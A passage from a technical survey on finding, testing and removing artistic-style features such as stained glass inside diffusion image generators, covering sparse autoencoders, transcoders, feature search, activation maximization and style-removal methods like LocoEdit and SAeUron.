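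Suppose that all the features together add up to 40 in the stained-glass images and 32 in the neutral ones. Four invented features would then score as follows:

| Feature active on | Stained-glass images | Neutral images | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark lines between colored areas | 6.0 (0.15) | 0.0 (0.00) | +0.15 |
| Window frames | 2.0 (0.05) | 0.0 (0.00) | +0.05 |
| Strong contrast | 10.0 (0.25) | 8.0 (0.25) | 0.00 |
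| Fur | 2.0 (0.05) | 6.4 (0.20) | −0.15 |

The contrast feature rises from 8.0 to 10.0, but its share of the total stays the same because the other features rise on average in the same proportion. The window-frame feature still gets a positive score. Restricting the average to the cat's body would remove most of that score, as would comparing with photographs of cats in churches. The fur feature shows that a style can also suppress features, so a complete list should include those with large negative scores.

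### Style features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on the four groups of cross-attention layers that most affect the image in SDXL Turbo, using 5,120 features per group and up to 160 active features per position. To test the features, they generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect. They then generated one of the images again while subtracting features of that image and adding features from the other. Their benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, one of which is style, with 47 examples.

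The best method should bring the picture close to the new prompt, measured by CLIP similarity, while changing it as little as possible, measured by LPIPS. SAE features did better than neurons in every category except deleting objects. The neurons came from the MLP layers, small networks that process each position separately. Each group had 51,200 neurons, ten times the number of SAE features.

Copying the whole difference in activations between the two images also worked very well. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more SAE features, the results approached those of copying the full difference. The SAE's advantage is that it allows smaller edits, which matters because changing a style should leave the rest of the picture the same.

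The researchers also counted how many of the selected features came from each group. For changes of style, color, material and background, most came from `up.0.1` (short for `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`), which LocoGen, InstantStyle and probably B-LoRA had already linked to style in SDXL. The SAE study trained on ordinary captions without naming any styles, so its result is an independent reason to look for stained glass in `up.0.1`. But a feature from this group isn't necessarily a style feature, since most of the features for changing backgrounds came from there too.

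Surkov and colleagues propose that the group in the down-block determines the composition, `up.0.0` adds local details, and `up.0.1` fills in color, texture and style. This fits the idea that LocoGen and B-LoRA located different parts of an image's content. The evidence for the down-block is mixed. Its features had strong effects when the researchers edited images by hand, but the selection score rarely picked them.

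The ordinary SDXL model uses classifier-free guidance, so adding a feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs largely cancels its effect. The researchers instead added the feature to the prompted run and subtracted it from the unprompted one.

### When a style can still change

Tinaz and colleagues used their SAEs to test when during denoising an intervention in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can change the layout or the style. To change the layout, they added an object's features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature's direction at every position. The features they chose for the middle stage of denoising were active on cartoons, paintings, and beach scenes with sea and sand.

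They tested the style interventions on 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words associated with the feature by any amount. A higher LPIPS value means the image changed more.

| Stage | Values of $t$ | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
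| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The study's text gives the early and final success rates the other way round, but the results for individual features in its table support the order here.)

An object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance, so only the early intervention reliably moved it. SANA likewise failed to correct misplaced objects later in denoising. Early style interventions changed the picture drastically but didn't give it the intended style. In the middle stage, the cartoon feature made images look more like cartoons without moving objects, and stronger interventions had a stronger effect. Final-stage interventions changed only small texture details.

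The success rates make the differences between stages look smaller than they are, because a random change would raise the similarity about half the time. The gains in similarity show these differences more clearly. The largest middle-stage gain, 0.028, came from the beach feature, which has more to do with content than rendering. The cartoon feature raised similarity by 0.010 in the early stage, 0.019 in the middle and 0.007 at the end, so the pattern also holds for an actual style, though less strongly.

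Two design choices could exaggerate the pattern. The researchers chose the style features at the middle stage, then looked for similar ones in the early and final SAEs by comparing the words associated with them. If the early SAE had no real cartoon feature, the early intervention failed because it added the wrong direction. The final stage is also half as long as each of the others, so the intervention had fewer denoising steps in which to act.

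*DifFRACT* reports an experiment that suppressed a group of watercolor features in the text stream while FLUX.1 schnell generated "A cat, watercolor painting" in four steps. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the style, but suppressing them in the last two left the image looking the same. This test used only one prompt, but a larger test with cats showed the same pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" early removed the animal from 72.2% of 36 images, while suppressing them late removed it from none.

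The two studies intervened in different places. In FLUX.1, the words "watercolor painting" matter mainly while they are shaping the image tokens. Across 20 analyses of image features, the text stream's share of the influence fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. Once the style is in the image stream, it is too late to suppress the text features. Tinaz and colleagues added their directions to the image activations, where a change midway through generation can still take effect. For stained glass, an intervention on the text should therefore start at the first step, while an intervention on image features should be tested over several ranges of steps.

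### Dead features and style in FLUX.1

The residual stream of FLUX.1 is harder to decompose. Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the features in an ordinary SAE were dead, apparently because a few dozen directions account for most of the variance in the residual stream. An SAE that minimizes squared error will fit those directions and not the rest, so it would miss a style that changes the activations only slightly. The researchers rotated the activations into uncorrelated components and divided each by its standard deviation, which gave every component the same weight. The share of dead features fell below 30%.

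They then tested whether the features had a clear meaning. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, images with the active areas marked and had it write an explanation of each feature, then judge whether further images fitted that explanation. SAE features generally scored higher than MLP neurons, but several neurons also scored very high, so a single neuron can have a clear meaning. The researchers warn that the method may favor simple properties such as color. A feature for large areas of bright blue could score well even if it had nothing to do with stained glass.

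They also tried ITDA, a simpler kind of dictionary that uses real activations as its directions and adds a new one whenever the existing ones reconstruct an activation badly. It scored similarly to the SAE. But when they inspected the features by hand, the ITDA features mostly represented general attributes such as colors and textures, while the SAE features represented concrete things such as hats and faces. ITDA may therefore be worth trying for a style, even though SAEs have received more attention.

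The anime feature that changed the output for "A cartoon" but not for "A person" comes from the same study. Any of the selection methods above would have picked it, because it was clearly active on anime images.

### Training features to match named concepts

SAEs learn without labels, so nothing guarantees that any one feature will correspond to stained glass. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, add a supervised stage. They train an SAE with an L1 penalty on the innermost layer of a U-Net, freeze it, and then use 1,000 images to learn a linear map for each concept. The map turns the feature values $z$ into a change in the activation:

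$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

Its training loss rewards changes that bring the image closer to the concept's description, as measured by CLIP, and penalizes other changes. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ count as the features for that concept.

He and colleagues check a feature by scaling its contribution and calculating an editing precision ratio. The ratio is the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in all other attributes, as measured by classifiers. For stained glass, one could divide the change in the style score by the change in the content score.

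The models in these experiments generate faces, dogs or churches and take no text prompts. The concepts included smiling, blond hair and wooden churches, which are part of what an image depicts. For smiling, editing a single feature gave a ratio of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the next-best method. For big noses, the ratios were much closer, at 1.06 and 1.04. Each result comes from 32 images and varies widely between them, so small differences mean little.

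These results don't show that a single SAE feature contains the whole concept. A classifier that used only the top feature for each facial attribute was 66% to 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the top 16 features raised accuracy to between 82% and 99%. Yet edits became less precise when He and colleagues changed more than one feature. Changing an attribute cleanly may therefore take fewer features than recognizing it.

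The direction that changes the face also comes from the supervised map $W_\Delta$, not from the SAE's decoder. The SAE feature only determines where and how strongly to apply that direction. This makes the method less useful for adding stained glass to a photograph, because scaling a feature whose value is zero has no effect.

### What watercolor consists of in FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* examines how a model assembles a style. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. This makes it possible to trace how features in earlier layers activate a feature in a later one. The paper trains a transcoder with 49,152 features for each stream in the first 16 double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 schnell.

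By comparing prompts with and without the style, they found a watercolor feature in the image stream at layer 11. They then calculated an attribution graph, a diagram of the earlier features that raise or lower it for a particular prompt and denoising step. With the model's attention weights held fixed, each earlier feature contributes

$$A_{i \to \text{watercolor}} = z_i\, v_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's value and $v_i$ is the effect that one unit of it has on the watercolor feature. For example, a haze feature with a value of 3 and an effect of 0.2 per unit would contribute 0.6.

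The graph contained no features for the object in the picture, which suggests that the watercolor feature responds to the style regardless of the subject. Its style-related part had five components:

- Three image features, at layers 8, 9 and 10. One of them was active on clouds and steam, and another on bright, multicolored things such as flags and colored pencils.
- A text feature at layer 7, active on words such as "light haze" and "smoke".
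- A text feature at layer 6, active on phrases such as "pastel-colored" and "lavender-colored".

These resemble how a person might describe watercolor, with its soft edges and pale, varied colors. To test them, the researchers changed all five features at once for the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". Multiplying the features' values by −15 weakened the watercolor look and made the cat more realistic, while multiplying them by +15 made the washes looser and the colors run. The subject stayed the same in both cases.

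The paper says that the five features strengthen or weaken the style monotonically, but the researchers tested only these two settings and the unmodified image. Multiplying by −15 reverses the features instead of just removing them, so the test doesn't show what the image would look like without them. The researchers left this case out of their blind evaluation because a style has no yes-or-no criterion for success, and they present it as an illustration, not a measured effect.

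### One feature or a combination

The watercolor example fits both answers. A single feature at layer 11 responds to watercolor, and several more general features at earlier layers help activate it. The model could also use the haze feature for a foggy landscape and the pastel feature for a child's bedroom. Whether a style appears as one feature or several may therefore depend on the layer. It can also depend on the SAE, since a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones.

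A graph like this also accounts for the value of only one feature, not the whole image. For image features in this study, the known features supplied on average only 46% of that value, and reconstruction and truncation error made up another 30%. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, then kept those that suggested a hypothesis they could test, so styles with a less orderly structure were less likely to become case studies.

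The same paper has firmer evidence for color. FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign red even when prompted for a white one. In a blind test with eight such prompts and 30 seeds each, the unmodified model produced the requested color in 36.2% of the images. Suppressing the main feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing three related text features as well raised it to 82.1%, but destroyed the object in 13.8% of the images. Even a simple visual attribute can therefore depend on several features. Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red one worked nearly as well (76.7%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a researcher may not need an attribution graph to find a useful group.

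A model seems likely to represent stained glass as a combination of features, because it could reuse outlines from comics, flat color areas from mosaics and glowing light from lamps. If so, increasing the outline feature alone should give a picture of a cat dark borders but no panes, and only increasing all three should make it look like stained glass. If one feature in a late layer has the same effect as all three, the model has already combined them by that layer, and steering there needs only one direction.

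## Finding the images and prompts that excite a style feature

Comparing prompts with and without "stained glass" finds features that are more active when the style is present, but doesn't show what in the picture activates them. To find out, a researcher can collect the images that activate a feature most, match features to a text description, optimize an input to activate a feature, or rank many ordinary prompts by how strongly they activate it. Most of these methods also work for a single neuron.

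### The most active images

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) added a little noise to real photographs and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They pooled each layer's activations over all positions, trained SAEs on the resulting vectors, and looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. Since the prompt was empty, the features could respond only to the picture. A researcher could do the same with real photographs of stained glass, even if the model misunderstands the phrase "stained glass".

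The features grouped images by different properties depending on the layer. On a dataset of cats and dogs, features in the middle block grouped animals in similar positions, those in the second up-block grouped animals of the same breed, and those in the third up-block grouped textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects, the middle block separated ships from elephants, while the second up-block grouped sketches and objects on white backgrounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that the second up-block may represent style or texture. If LocoGen numbered whole layers from zero, its style layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also in this block. A search for a stained-glass feature could reasonably start there.

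They measured consistency as the standard deviation of the class labels of a feature's ten most active images, averaged over 1,000 features. On the pets, the second up-block had the lowest value, at 8.59, compared with 9.48 for the middle block. On Caltech-101 the order reversed, with 21.33 for the second up-block and 9.35 for the middle block. A standard deviation treats labels as numbers, so two breeds with distant label numbers count as less alike than two with adjacent numbers. For a style such as stained glass, the share of the ten images that show it would be easier to interpret.

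Pooling over positions suits a style that covers the whole picture, but it can hide a feature that is active only on one object, such as a cat. Xu and colleagues looked at patches instead. They generated 10,000 images from ordinary captions and, for each feature, found the position in every image where the feature was most active. They cropped a square four tokens wide around that position and kept the 64 patches with the highest activations. In SANA-Sprint, each patch covers 128 by 128 pixels of a 1,024-pixel-wide image.

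Each image can contribute only one patch. Neighboring positions usually have similar activations, so without this rule all 64 patches could come from one large stained-glass window and look consistent only for that reason. If patches from 64 different images show lead lines across cats, teapots and bicycles, the feature probably responds to the lead lines.

However, a small patch leaves out the surrounding context. Lead lines and colored panes look much the same on a cat's body as in a window behind it, so the researcher should look at the full image with the active area marked.

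### Weak activations and near misses

The most active images can make a feature look more specific than it is, because they leave out whatever activates it more weakly. Suppose a feature is active in 2,000 images, and the top 64 all show stained glass, but only 40 of the other 1,936 do. Then about 95% of the images that activate the feature contain no stained glass. Those images might show comics, tiled floors and bare branches against the sky, which all have dark lines around brighter areas.

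The remedy is to divide the range of activations into bands and inspect a random sample from each. Feature displays can also hide weak activations. For example, the activation maps in *DifFRACT* omit values below 20% of each example's maximum for clarity. This is sensible for a figure, but a researcher testing a stained-glass feature should also look at the maps without this cutoff.

Near misses are images that share one property with the style but not the others. They can show which property activates the feature:

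| Test image | What a high activation would suggest |
|---|---|
| A mosaic cat | The feature responds to colored pieces with lines between them. |
| A photograph of a cat under a church window | It responds to stained glass as an object. |
| A comic-book cat with heavy outlines | It responds to dark outlines. |
| A photograph of a cat in colored light | It responds to glowing color. |
| A stained-glass bicycle | It responds to the style on an unusual subject, as it should. |

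A high activation on the mosaic doesn't rule the feature out, since the model may use one feature for both styles, but it does mean the label "stained glass" is too narrow. Stained-glass images that don't activate the feature are equally informative. If the feature is inactive on pale, modern glass, it may represent only the medieval kind.

The AUROC summarizes such a test in one number. It measures how often a random stained-glass image activates the feature more than a random image from the other group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues chose a nudity feature using one set of labelled images and tested it on 118 others from different scenes and prompt templates, where it reached an AUROC of 0.980. The result for stained glass would depend heavily on the comparison images, because a feature that perfectly separates stained glass from ordinary photographs could still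 fail to separate it from mosaics.

### Searching features by text

Inspecting 18,432 features by eye takes too long, and having a vision-language model describe each one, as Shabalin and colleagues did, means running the model on the whole dictionary. Xu and colleagues developed D-Scope, a way to search without written descriptions. It uses SigLIP 2, a Google model that, like CLIP, gives matching images and texts similar vectors.

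A feature's decoder direction can't be compared with text directly, because it belongs to the generator's activations and not to SigLIP 2's embedding space. D-Scope therefore represents each feature by its patches. If $P_{ij}$ is patch $j$ of feature $i$ and $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, the feature's position in the embedding space is the weighted centroid

$$v_i = \nu\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\right)$$

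where $E_V$ is SigLIP 2's image encoder and $\nu$ rescales a vector to length 1. A patch with an activation of 10 counts five times as much as one with an activation of 2. Building this index takes one pass over the 10,000 images, and every later search can reuse it.

In direct retrieval, the query is the embedding of the text, $r_{\text{dir}} = t(q)$, where $t$ is SigLIP 2's text encoder followed by the same rescaling. The search returns the feature with the highest cosine similarity:

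$$i^\star = \arg\max_i\ r^\top v_i$$

With the query "stained glass cat", this can easily return a feature for cats. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference query that names only the part to ignore:

$$r_{\text{con}} = \nu\big(t(\text{"stained glass cat"}) - t(\text{"cat"})\big)$$

This example uses invented embeddings with three dimensions, for cats, glass panes and churches. The query "stained glass cat" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "cat" is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting "cat" from the query gives (−0.2, 0.6, 0), or about (−0.32, 0.95, 0) after rescaling to length 1.

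| Feature | Centroid | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat fur | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Panes and lead lines | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Church windows | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Direct retrieval picks the cat feature. Contrastive retrieval picks the feature for panes and lead lines, but the church-window feature comes a close second because subtracting "cat" doesn't remove the church. In a real embedding space, "stained glass" probably points partly toward churches, which could put the church-window feature first. Using "cat beside a stained-glass window" as the reference might help, as it does with matched prompts. Xu and colleagues tested queries for colors, materials, textures and similar changes to an object, but not for rendering styles, so their results don't show how well either reference would work.

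If the original prompt already specifies a competing property, D-Scope includes that property in the reference. To turn a watercolor cat into stained glass, D-Scope would use "watercolor cat" as the reference instead of "cat". The difference between the two queries then points away from watercolor as well as toward stained glass.

The search always returns the best match in the index, even if no feature fits the query well. A centroid can also misrepresent a feature that responds to two different things. If half the feature's patches show leaded glass and half show giraffe skin, their average lies between the two and may match neither description. The researcher should check the 64 patches for each of the top ten or so matches, since both problems are immediately visible there.

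*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains a language model to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations. It replaces a placeholder's hidden state in the language model with an activation, rescaled to the same length. Some training questions are about things the prompt specified, such as what a person is repairing, and others are about details it left open, such as the color of a letter. Asking such a model how the cat is rendered at each layer and step would show whether an activation contains information about the style, but not which feature carries it.

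### Whether the dictionary has a usable feature

A search by text can only find features that the SAE has learned and uses. SAEs are usually judged by how much of the variance in the activations they reconstruct, but this is a poor guide to how many features they use. Xu and colleagues compared 150 SAEs, trained on five layers of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt with the L1, TopK and JumpReLU rules and five ways of preparing the activations. They measured how many features had been active during the last 256,000 training tokens. They also sampled 184 features from each SAE and counted those that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

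| Dictionary | Variance explained | Features in use | Sampled features active in enough images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 2, TopK | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 20, TopK, centered | 96.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 26, TopK | 85.3% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 26, JumpReLU, centered | 92.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

The dictionary in the first row reconstructs its activations almost perfectly, but only one of its 184 sampled features was active in enough images. The likely cause is that a few directions account for most of the variance, as Shabalin and colleagues found in FLUX.1.

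Of the two SANA-Sprint dictionaries, the one that explains more variance again uses far fewer distinct features. It explains more partly because it activates about 222 features per position on average, compared with 64 for TopK. Comparing reconstructions is therefore misleading unless the SAEs activate similar numbers of features per position.

Centering was the most effective remedy in this comparison. It starts the SAE's bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ at the average activation instead of zero, so the features don't have to reconstruct what all activations share. In every matched comparison, centering increased the number of features in use. Xu and colleagues recommend centered TopK SAEs for inspecting features, but found that no design was best at every layer.

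The similarity score for a feature's patches also doesn't show how few features are active in enough images, because it covers only the features that are. A dictionary with a few clear features can therefore score as well as one with thousands. Across models and layers, the median similarity score was 0.225 for centered TopK dictionaries and 0.234 for centered JumpReLU dictionaries, but the median share of sampled features active in enough images was 75.3% for TopK and only 6.0% for JumpReLU.

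These measures also make rare styles harder to find. D-Scope indexes a feature only if it is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images. If only 30 of those images contain stained glass, a feature that responds only to stained glass can't qualify, while a broader feature for colored patterns can. The search would then return the broader feature, with no indication that a better one existed. Adding a few hundred stained-glass prompts with varied subjects to the image set would solve this without retraining the SAE.

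### Building an input by optimization

A collection of images can reveal only what it happens to contain. Activation maximization instead constructs an input that makes a chosen component as active as possible. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to SAE features in a network that classifies images. It starts from random pixels and uses gradient ascent to solve

$$\max_x\ \phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

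Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of feature $l$ on image $x$. The second term penalizes extreme pixel values, and the third penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. At every step, the method also applies random transformations to the image, so the result can't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Without such restrictions, optimization often produces high-frequency noise that activates the feature but shows nothing recognizable. But these restrictions can also hide part of a style. For example, a strong penalty on pixel differences would blur the lead lines in stained glass.

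Researchers have used activation maximization on image networks since about 2009, and by 2017 better restrictions on the generated images had made them much easier to recognize. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied neurons in CLIP's image encoder using images made this way, together with the real images that activated each neuron most. Some neurons responded to a particular character in photographs, drawings and written text, and others responded to artistic styles. These neurons show that a network can represent a style compactly, but not how a generator draws it. Stable Diffusion 1 uses only CLIP's text encoder, so the image encoder's neurons play no part when it generates a stained-glass image.

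Inside a generator, the activation depends on the noise, the denoising step and the prompt. The simplest thing to optimize is the prompt embedding $e$, with the generator's weights fixed:

$$e^\star = \arg\max_e\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_\rho(e,\ \text{seed}_j) - \lambda\lVert e - e_0\rVert^2$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the average value of the feature over image positions, and $e_0$ is the embedding of an ordinary prompt such as "a cat". Averaging over seeds keeps the result from depending on one noise pattern, and the penalty keeps the embedding close to one the model can interpret. The researcher would then generate images from $e^\star$ and see whether they show a glass cat, a church or nonsense.

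Little published work seems to optimize a prompt to excite a neuron or SAE feature inside an image generator. Two related methods optimize a prompt for a different target. According to the survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024), Hedlin and colleagues optimized a prompt embedding to maximize the generator's cross-attention at a chosen place in an image. The resulting embedding describes that place and doesn't explain a feature. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates chosen neurons in a separate image classifier. Gradients pass from the classifier through the frozen generator to the prompt, and the generator keeps the images realistic. Replacing the classifier's neurons with a feature inside Stable Diffusion would test this method on the generator itself.

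*ADAPT* (2026) is a closer equivalent for language models. It searches for text that maximizes an SAE feature's activation. The resulting prompt is made of real tokens that a person can read and reuse, whereas an optimized embedding usually doesn't correspond to exact words.

Textual inversion, a widely used technique from 2022, also optimizes an embedding, but it tries to match reference images. Given a few stained-glass pictures, it learns an embedding $v$ for a new word by solving

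$$v^\star = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy version of a reference image, and $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt containing the new word. The model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The learned word can then replace "stained glass" in new prompts, which is useful when ordinary words describe a style badly. The reference images should cover varied subjects, as with CSD.

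Checking which features a learned word activates may not reliably find the style's components. *Finding DoRI* (2025) constructed 100 different prompt embeddings that all produced the same memorized training image. With the same starting noise, these embeddings caused clearly different activations in the first denoising step. Memorized images are a special case, but two learned words that both produce stained glass might also activate different components. It is therefore safer to repeat textual inversion from several starting points and keep only the features that respond every time.

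### Ranking ordinary prompts

Searching a list of readable prompts avoids most of the problems of optimization. *DifFRACT* ran 100,000 prompts from a Midjourney dataset through FLUX.1 schnell. At each denoising step, it recorded each feature's highest value for every prompt, then kept the five prompts with the highest values for that feature and step.

One text feature was active on "Irish flags", "Mexico" and "Santa", which the researchers suggest share a palette of green, red and white. Someone writing test prompts for a color feature would probably not think of Santa. Similarly, a stained-glass feature could respond to butterfly wings or Art Nouveau lamps, which would be useful additions to the near misses.

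The researchers chose which features to inspect with the score

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \max_t\ Z_t(f)\,\sqrt{q_t(f)}$$

$Z_t$ is how far the feature's highest value lies above its average, in standard deviations. $q_t$ is the share of prompts for which it is among the 128 most active features. The second factor lowers the score of features that only a few prompts activate. In an invented example, a feature with $Z_t = 30$ that is in the top 128 for 40 of the 100,000 prompts scores 0.6, while one with $Z_t = 10$ that is in the top 128 for 4,000 scores 2. This scoring suits exploring a dictionary, but it makes a feature for an unusual style easy to miss. Someone looking for stained glass would do better to select candidates by comparing matched prompts, then use the large collection to see what else activates them.

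The most informative denoising step also varies by feature. At layer 6 of FLUX.1 schnell, image features for red objects and white areas were most active in the first two of four steps, while those for edges, wires and grids were most active in the last two. A stained-glass image contains both saturated colors and a network of lines, and averaging over all steps could hide the difference between a feature for the colors and one for the lines. The researcher should therefore rank the prompts separately at each step.

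At layer 6, nearly every text feature the researchers inspected matched a recognizable word, phrase or theme. At layer 18, most were active on the end-of-prompt token, so highlighting the active word is useful only in the earlier layers.

A targeted search for prompts that excite a stained-glass feature could combine 20 subjects with phrases such as "stained glass", "leaded glass", "cathedral window", "mosaic" and "comic book". It would rank the phrases by the feature's activation, averaged over subjects and seeds. Within each image, the feature's average value over the subject is a better measure than its highest value anywhere in the image, which a small window in one corner could raise. The ranking may also reveal a phrase worth trying as a prompt because it activates the feature more than "stained glass" does.

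### What excites a feature and what it writes

These methods show what activates a feature, but not how the feature changes the image. The two are related because a feature's decoder direction is trained to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature is active. But the visible effect depends on how later layers respond to that direction, so a feature that activates on stained glass may not produce it.

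*SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept from features that produce it in a language model's output, and finds that selecting features by their effect on the output can improve steering. Xu and colleagues, who credit the distinction to this paper, think it may explain one of their own results. Contrastive retrieval was better than direct retrieval at making the requested change, but it didn't consistently leave the rest of the image alone. Their search uses only the patches that activate a feature, which provide no information about side effects.

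*DifFRACT* found text features in FLUX.1 schnell that responded to the idea of emptiness but had little influence on the image. They were active on words such as "empty" and on "without" in "a room without a cat". When these features were amplified, the cat was absent from only 12.5% of 80 images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it from all 80.

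Two features can also respond to the same things and have different effects. *DifFRACT* found an image feature at layer 11 and another at layer 12 that were both active on reflections and had similar activation maps. Suppressing either one could remove or weaken a reflection. When the reflection was removed or weakened, the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 images for the layer 11 feature, but in only 18 of 48 for the layer 12 feature. Looking at the images that most activated each feature would not have shown that the layer 11 feature was better for editing.

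Surkov and colleagues therefore study features in SDXL Turbo in two ways. They collect the images that activate a feature most strongly, and they add the feature during generation with an empty prompt to see what appears. For a stained glass feature, the collected images should show leaded panes on many subjects, and the images generated from the empty prompt should also contain panes. A failure with the empty prompt isn't conclusive, since a feature may need a related prompt, as the anime feature in FLUX.1 seemed to. A feature that produces nothing with the empty prompt should be tested again with "a cat" and then with "a cat, mosaic".

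## Switching a style feature off to test it

A feature can be active on every stained-glass image, and even produce panes when the prompt is empty, without being necessary for the style. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher disables it and generates "a cat, stained glass" again from the same noise. If the model relies on the feature specifically for stained glass, the panes and lead lines should disappear and the cat should remain. Disabling the feature should not change a watercolor cat.

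Researchers learn more from switching off a feature when the style disappears than when it remains. If only the style disappears, the model needed that feature to produce it, at least for the prompts tested. If the style remains, another layer or feature may be producing it, or the researchers may have picked the wrong feature.

### Three scores and a control

In UnlearnCanvas, Zhang and colleagues defined three scores for removal. Each depends on how a classifier labels images generated after the intervention.

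| Score | Name in the benchmark | Prompts | An image counts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target suppressed | Unlearning accuracy (UA) | Name the disabled style | The classifier doesn't recognize that style |
| Other styles retained | In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) | Name other styles | The classifier recognizes the requested style |
| Objects retained | Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) | Name objects | The classifier recognizes the requested object |

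An intervention that ruins the whole image also raises the first score, and that score is rarely zero even without an intervention. If the classifier mislabels 5% of unmodified stained-glass images, an intervention that does nothing will score 5%.

A useful control is to disable a feature chosen for a different style. With the watercolor feature off, the prompt "a cat, stained glass" should still produce a stained-glass image. If it doesn't, the intervention is damaging styles in general, and losing the style when the stained-glass feature is off is little evidence that this feature controls stained glass in particular.

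### Changing the weights with LocoEdit

Basu and colleagues removed styles by editing the cross-attention layers that LocoGen had located. Their method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices so that these layers treat the style words as neutral words. LocoEdit resembles the earlier prompt swap, but its change is permanent.

For stained glass, a researcher would write $N$ pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of stained glass" and "a house in the style of a painting". The embeddings of the last style token ("glass") become the rows of a matrix $X_s$, and those of the corresponding neutral token become the rows of $X_n$. If $\hat W$ is a layer's original key matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimizes

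$$\lVert X_s W - X_n \hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the new matrix gives the style token the key that the neutral token used to have. The second keeps the new matrix close to the original. The solution printed in the paper uses a matrix that it never defines and two names for $\lambda$, so it is safer to derive it from the objective. Setting the gradient with respect to $W$ to zero gives

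$$X_s^\top (X_s W - X_n \hat W) + \lambda (W - \hat W) = 0$$

and collecting the terms in $W$ gives

$$W = (X_s^\top X_s + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_s^\top X_n + \lambda I)\,\hat W$$

This is ridge regression. The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$, even with only a few prompts, so the edit needs no training. The same formula gives the new value matrix.

With a single pair of prompts, one can see what the edit does to any other token. If $x_s$ and $x_n$ are the two embeddings, a token with embedding $u$ gets the key

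$$uW = u\hat W + \frac{u \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_s \rVert^2 + \lambda}\,(x_n - x_s)\hat W$$

For example, if $\lVert x_s \rVert^2$ is 9 and $\lambda$ is 1, the key for the style token moves 90% of the way to the neutral key. A token whose embedding $u$ is at right angles to $x_s$ keeps its old key, but the key of a token with $u \cdot x_s = 4.5$ shifts half as far as the style token's. The edit therefore also affects words whose embeddings resemble that of "glass" in "stained glass", which might include "mosaic" or the "glass" in "a glass of water".

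Basu and colleagues report that LocoEdit removed artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. The CLIP score for the style fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney. They also found that editing only the located layers worked better than editing every layer.

The edits failed in DeepFloyd. The researchers blame its T5 encoder, because the tokens after the style words also carry information about the style, and the edit doesn't reach them. The failure therefore doesn't show that DeepFloyd could draw the style without the located layers.

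LocoEdit's main results measure how much of the style disappeared, which covers only the first of the three scores.

### Reversing a feature with SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) change SAE features during generation without changing the model's weights. They used the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. To decide where to put the SAE, they bypassed each cross-attention block in turn. Bypassing `up.1.2`, in the second up-block, removed the style almost completely. Kim and colleagues had already suggested that this up-block represents style or texture.

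Cywiński and Deja trained the style SAE, which has 20,480 features, on activations from 50 denoising steps for 81,600 prompts. The prompts covered 20 objects with and without each of the 50 styles. One feature per step was enough for every style, and at each step they chose the feature whose share of the total activation was highest in images of the target style compared with the rest.

At each image position, the method changes that feature's value $s$ according to

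$$s' = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\mu_{\text{style}}\,s & \text{if } s > \mu_{\text{all}} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

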